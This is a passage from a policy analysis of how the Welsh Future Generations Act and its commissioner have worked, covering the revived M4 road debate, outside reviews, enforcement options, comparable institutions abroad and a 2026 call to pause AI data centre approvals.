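The decision has stood for seven years, but the road is being debated again. The new Welsh Government, led by Plaid Cymru, ruled out the black route in the summer of 2026, a few months after the party's leader had campaigned for a new road. On 6 October the deputy transport minister, Mark Hooper, announced an 18-month study of "roads-based" options. These could include a different new motorway or wider tunnels, according to a BBC report quoted in *In search of the least best solution* (Ames, 2026). Consultants had already reviewed the options but left out tolls and road charging because the government was not pursuing them. Ames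 calls this circular, a criticism similar to Howe's complaint in 2017 that ministers had considered too few alternatives.

Nation.Cymru's *Third Menai crossing plans revived as ministers announce study into M4 road* (2026) reported that Hooper also restarted design work on a third crossing of the Menai Strait in north Wales. The previous government had dropped that scheme after a review of road building. Howe's statement that Wales had pretty much stopped building roads now looks less secure.

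Derek Walker, her successor, intervened on the day of the announcement. Before it, he urged ministers not to "take Wales backwards" and pointed to the summer's extreme heat and wildfires, according to *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans* (Price, 2026). After Hooper spoke, Walker's office said the transport plans must pass a "future generations test".

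Labour has changed its mind about the road it cancelled. Skates, who received Howe's first letter and now leads the party in Wales, supports an amended black route (Black, 2026, *A U-turn too far*). On 21 October Labour put a motion to the Senedd calling for work on a relief road. In late November ministers were still studying road options while continuing with the public transport improvements planned under Labour, according to *Councillors demand relief road instead of junction closure 'carnage'* (Nicholas Thomas, 2026).

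Drakeford's refusal does not bind any of these politicians. He based it on the budget at the time and his own judgement about the Gwent Levels, and another minister could weigh both differently. If Hooper's study keeps to its timetable, it will finish around April 2028. Ministers could then lawfully approve a new motorway if they had followed the Act's procedures.

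## What have outside reviews found about whether such institutions work?

The two main outside reviews of the Welsh Act agree that it has changed the way many public bodies talk and plan, but has not changed the public sector as a whole. Adrian Crompton, the Auditor General for Wales, published *No Time to Lose* in April 2025. The Senedd's Equality and Social Justice Committee published *Fit for the Future?* in March 2026, which the Senedd announced under the headline *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026).

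### What the Auditor General and the committee found

Crompton drew on his office's work under the Act, chiefly its examinations of how public bodies set objectives and take steps to meet them. This evidence covers how councils and health boards plan in much more detail than what their plans achieve. He found that the Act was "changing conversations" and influencing longer-term planning and day-to-day decisions. He also found bodies that had given it "little or no explicit consideration", and he concluded that it "is not driving the system-wide change that was intended". He said the health system in particular still had progress to make.

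The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee took evidence from May to December 2025. It received 59 written submissions, held hearings on five days and heard from nearly 350 members of the public. Many of the submissions came from bodies describing their own work under the Act, or from charities that want more from it. The committee did not measure outcomes itself, so its report is better evidence of people's opinions of the Act than of its effects.

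Some of that opinion was favourable. The National Infrastructure Commission for Wales credited the Act with a "culture shift" that had produced new teams and given long-term thinking more prominence in decisions. Witnesses also named organisations that have adopted the Act's ideas without any legal duty, including universities, the Football Association of Wales and the Principality Building Society. Because these organisations faced no threat of enforcement, their example is some evidence that persuasion can work, although organisations that volunteer can also choose the easy parts.

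Few of the members of the public the committee met knew about the Act. They liked its aims once someone had explained them, but most felt that public bodies ignored their views. One said the council listened only about minor things, "like picking benches for a park". Anwen Elias of Aberystwyth University reported that the Act had led public bodies to make only simple changes, or none, to how they involve people. The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, warned of "future-generations washing", in which a body adopts the Act's vocabulary and carries on as before. Howe had complained of much the same thing in the Act's first three years.

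The committee thought public bodies were meeting their planning and reporting duties adequately. But the Welsh Local Government Association said people often ignored the reports, and the Vale of Glamorgan Council said that preparing the local assessment and plan took up nearly half of each five-year cycle. Bird's bill would have added yearly spending reports and impact assessments, so he would need to answer these complaints. Walker, whose legal duties include monitoring public bodies' progress towards their objectives, told the committee that assessing this progress was "impossible" because the bodies set their objectives in such a piecemeal way.

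Nobody has established whether the Act is worth its cost. Crompton had not tried to assess this, and thought doing so would be difficult if not impossible. An academic, Adrian Kay, scoped an evaluation for the Welsh Government, but ministers said they could not commit their successors to carrying it out.

Several of these problems were already known in 2021, when the Senedd's Public Accounts Committee asked for a simpler set of local partnerships and for a review of the Act early in the next Senedd term. The committee drew on reports that Howe and the Auditor General had published in 2020. The review began in the last year of that term. By then the number of partnerships had grown, and the later committee called them an "alphabet soup".

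### Preventative spending

The committee's finding on prevention matters most to Bird. It called the failure to build prevention into decision-making "the most pressing challenge" for the Act and for public services. The Welsh Sports Association said this happens when money is short and decision-makers cut services they are not legally required to provide, even if those services do long-term good.

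Walker had asked the Welsh Government to ring-fence money for prevention and increase it over time. Crompton made a looser recommendation, that ministers also explore other ways of encouraging investment, such as pooling budgets and finding out how much bodies spend on prevention. The government rejected both recommendations. Its reply to Crompton argued mainly against ring-fencing, which Walker had asked for but Crompton had not.

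Jane Hutt, then the minister responsible, also told the committee that prevention was hard to separate from other spending because it should influence every policy decision. The committee did not accept this, and was probably right, since Walker's office and the government have already agreed on a definition of prevention. When Walker asked public bodies to use it to map their spending, ministers accepted the idea in principle but doubted that one method would suit every service.

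Hutt's objection applies to Bird's bill, which would have required every public body to sort its spending in this way. The difficulty is real, but it justifies using rough figures rather than none. Without them, Bird cannot tell from Wales whether a legal duty to consider prevention raises the share of money spent on it.

### The Commissioner's own reports

Walker also provides evidence, but his own office works in the field he is reporting on. His *Future Generations Report 2025* (2025) drew on national progress reports, meetings with hundreds of people from public bodies, and Howe's two section 20 reviews. His less flattering statements are easier to trust, such as his statement to the Senedd committee that Wales was "not on track" to achieve the seven well-being goals.

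The reported successes need careful reading. In *A year of impact powering change*, Walker wrote that his office had encouraged 15 councils to develop local food resilience plans. The Commissioner's *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026) says only that 15 councils "accept they need to develop" such a plan, and that the office is helping three of them. The same document records that all 13 public services boards are now working on climate risk assessments, up from half before his 2025 report. His advice may well have prompted this change in what boards do, but an assessment does not itself protect people from floods.

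### Section 20 reviews

By the time of the committee's report, commissioners had used their strongest power, the section 20 review, only twice in ten years. Howe carried out both. One looked at how public bodies buy goods and services. The other, begun on 31 January 2022, examined how the Welsh Government applied the Act to itself and involved more than 40 evidence sessions with ministers, civil servants and others.

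The committee judged that commissioners had used the power effectively. The Institute of Welsh Affairs told the committee it was unclear whether the reviews had led to any change. Howe answered that the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to get a public body to act. That is plausible and would help explain why she used the power so rarely, but outsiders have little evidence to check when threats are made in private.

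Another reason is that reviews are expensive, and Howe said commissioners depended on ministers to fund them. The office used to build up reserves for reviews until a change in accounting rules prevented it, which the committee called "unacceptable".

Walker has since started his own review, the third under the Act. Business News Wales' *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet* (2026) reported his announcement of Project Ynni (*ynni* is Welsh for energy) on 15 July. The project covers how ministers and public bodies plan energy projects, and whether communities get a fair share of the benefits. Walker's office took contributions over the summer, and by mid-November the Commissioner's website listed the formal review as under way. It is too recent to settle the argument about whether these reviews work.

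### The Act in court

Anyone seeking judicial review must first persuade a judge that the case is arguable. Walker told the committee that, as he understood it, none of the "very few attempts" to use the Act had got past this stage (Haines, 2025, *Future generations law 'lacks teeth and funding'*). The best-known attempt challenged Neath Port Talbot council's decision to close Cymer Afan Comprehensive School. Mrs Justice Lambert refused permission for the case to proceed in 2019. She considered that the Act set a general, aspirational target for the benefit of a class of people, and that judicial review was not the way to enforce it. The charity Food Sense Wales told the committee about other failed attempts, against planning decisions on fast-food outlets.

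Caer Smyth was more hopeful. She pointed out that the rules on environmental impact assessment are also largely procedural, and that courts have long been willing to enforce them. But a developer who needs an environmental assessment must produce a particular document before getting consent, so a judge can see whether it exists and what it leaves out. Under the Welsh Act, by contrast, a few paragraphs in a committee paper may be enough to show that a body took the five ways of working into account.

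Bird's bill would have come closer to the environmental model because its impact assessments would have given a judge a document to check. However, the bill's special right to sue did not cover those assessments.

### Persuasion or enforcement

Mick Antoniw, a Labour member of the committee who had helped scrutinise the original bill, said that failing to give the Act "proper teeth" had been a mistake from the beginning. Wales Environment Link, a network of environmental charities, thought advice had been the right approach while public bodies were learning their duties, but that the approach now had to change. The Welsh Local Government Association, which represents councils that would face any new penalties, said the Act had no obvious tools for testing whether decisions advanced the goals.

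Howe, Crompton and Jane Davidson, the former minister who first proposed the Act, all know it unusually well and preferred encouraging a change of culture to stricter enforcement. Davidson saw the Act as a "constitutional framework" and opposed putting penalties in it, though she agreed that commissioners could use section 20 more. The Welsh NHS Confederation and Natural Resources Wales also feared that stricter enforcement would replace collaboration with box-ticking. Both have an interest in saying so, but the fear is reasonable. The economist Calvin Jones wanted more accountability but described the same problem. In evidence that Haines reported, he said that once a commissioner starts naming and shaming, public bodies lose interest in encouragement and begin ticking boxes.

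Jones also speculated that Mark Drakeford may have avoided citing the Act as his reason for cancelling the M4 relief road because doing so might have exposed the decision to judicial review. If Jones was right, easier access to the courts could make ministers less willing to cite the Act to justify their decisions, which would be a poor result for a law meant to change how they reason.

Howe told the committee that a commissioner should also be able to follow up section 20 reviews formally, and to apply to the courts when a public body fails to comply with a review's requirements. The committee asked the next government to consider a wider power that would cover any decision "contrary to the principles and goals of the Act".

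Howe's version looks better because a judge can compare a body's conduct with a written recommendation and the body's published response. The committee's version would have a better-funded claimant go to court over the same broad goals that individuals have already failed to enforce. It also seems inconsistent with the committee's warning that too much enforcement could damage the Commissioner's relationship with public bodies. However, a body can comply with the Act by publishing a good reason for refusing a recommendation, so Howe's proposed power would mostly affect bodies that ignored a review or gave a bad answer.

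Bird's bill went well beyond both, since it would have let anyone sue over unmet objectives and allowed a court to impose a fine. The witnesses who had run or audited the Welsh system did not ask for anything like that.

### Israel and Hungary

Suzanna Nesom of the University of York and Eleanor MacKillop of the Wales Centre for Public Policy warned the committee about making commissioners too powerful, citing Israel as an example. The Knesset, Israel's parliament, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 and appointed a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham, to lead it. He could delay legislation while he prepared an opinion on it. Nesom and MacKillop said powers like this led to the end of the post after a single term.

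The all-party group whose paper Bird used had put more stress on the office's dependence on one personality. Both explanations may be true, but they have different remedies. If the power to delay bills was the problem, a new body should not have it. If the problem was reliance on Shoham, a commission with several members, like the one in Bird's 2021–22 bill, would be safer.

Hungary's case is harder to interpret. Its parliament elected an environmental lawyer, Sándor Fülöp, as ombudsman for future generations in 2008. He could investigate complaints from the public and go to court, so his role was closer to that of Bird's commission than Shoham's was. In 2012 a new law merged Hungary's separate ombudsmen into one office and made the ombudsman for future generations a deputy within it. The ombudsman for minorities also lost his independent office. A government that wanted fewer independent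 watchdogs would have threatened Fülöp's post even if he had only given advice.

Finland's parliamentary Committee for the Future, which has no veto, has existed since 1993. The School of International Futures, a non-profit, told the Senedd committee that Wales had balanced support and scrutiny, which most other countries' experiments had failed to do. These few cases suggest that bodies that only advise last longer than those that can block decisions, but not that they achieve more, because governments have little reason to abolish a body that never obstructs them.

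Bird's commission could not have delayed a bill, so the Israeli example counts against it less than it first appears. The risk to it would have come from ministers, whose departments it could have taken to court. A government with a secure majority could repeal the law or, more quietly, cut the commission's budget. Jones said any Welsh government wanting to "hobble" the Commissioner could simply withhold money. He proposed taking 0.1 per cent from the budget of every body under the Act, which would raise about £30 million a year, nearly 19 times what the office gets now. The committee preferred to move the Commissioner's appointment and funding from ministers to the Senedd. Either change would probably protect a commissioner better than another legal power, and Bird's supporters could argue for both.

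### Data centres and the new Welsh Government

A recent dispute shows how the present arrangement works. *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres* (Price, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Walker called on the Welsh Government to stop approving new AI data centres until it had national guidance and safeguards in place. The timing made sense because one site planned on Anglesey would have more than twice the 2024 capacity of all data centres in Wales (Woodgate, 2026, *Data centres in Wales*), and Welsh planning policy does not explicitly mention data centres.

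Walker cannot impose a pause, but ministers can intervene in individual cases. In September they issued a holding direction on a plan to build a data centre at a Cardiff park-and-ride site, which could take the decision away from the council (Molloy, 2026, *Data centre plans put on hold as ministers intervene*). Adam Price, the minister for enterprise and energy, had said before Walker's call that Wales should gain from data centres and not merely host them. On 4 December, *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales* (Shipton, 2026) reported that the charity CPRW had backed Walker. CPRW wants approvals to stop until someone has assessed the centres' combined effect on the environment.

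The same ministers have inherited the committee's recommendations. The previous government had told the committee that it saw no need for further change on enforcement, though Hutt thought a later evaluation could usefully include the question. When Plaid Cymru took office in May 2026, *A Warning from the Future* (Walker, 2026) urged the new government to choose long-term action over short-term fixes. Walker also planned to ask the government for an updated response to his 2025 recommendations by 1 November. The committee wants draft findings from a government review of the Act by June 2027 and any changes in force before the 2030 election.
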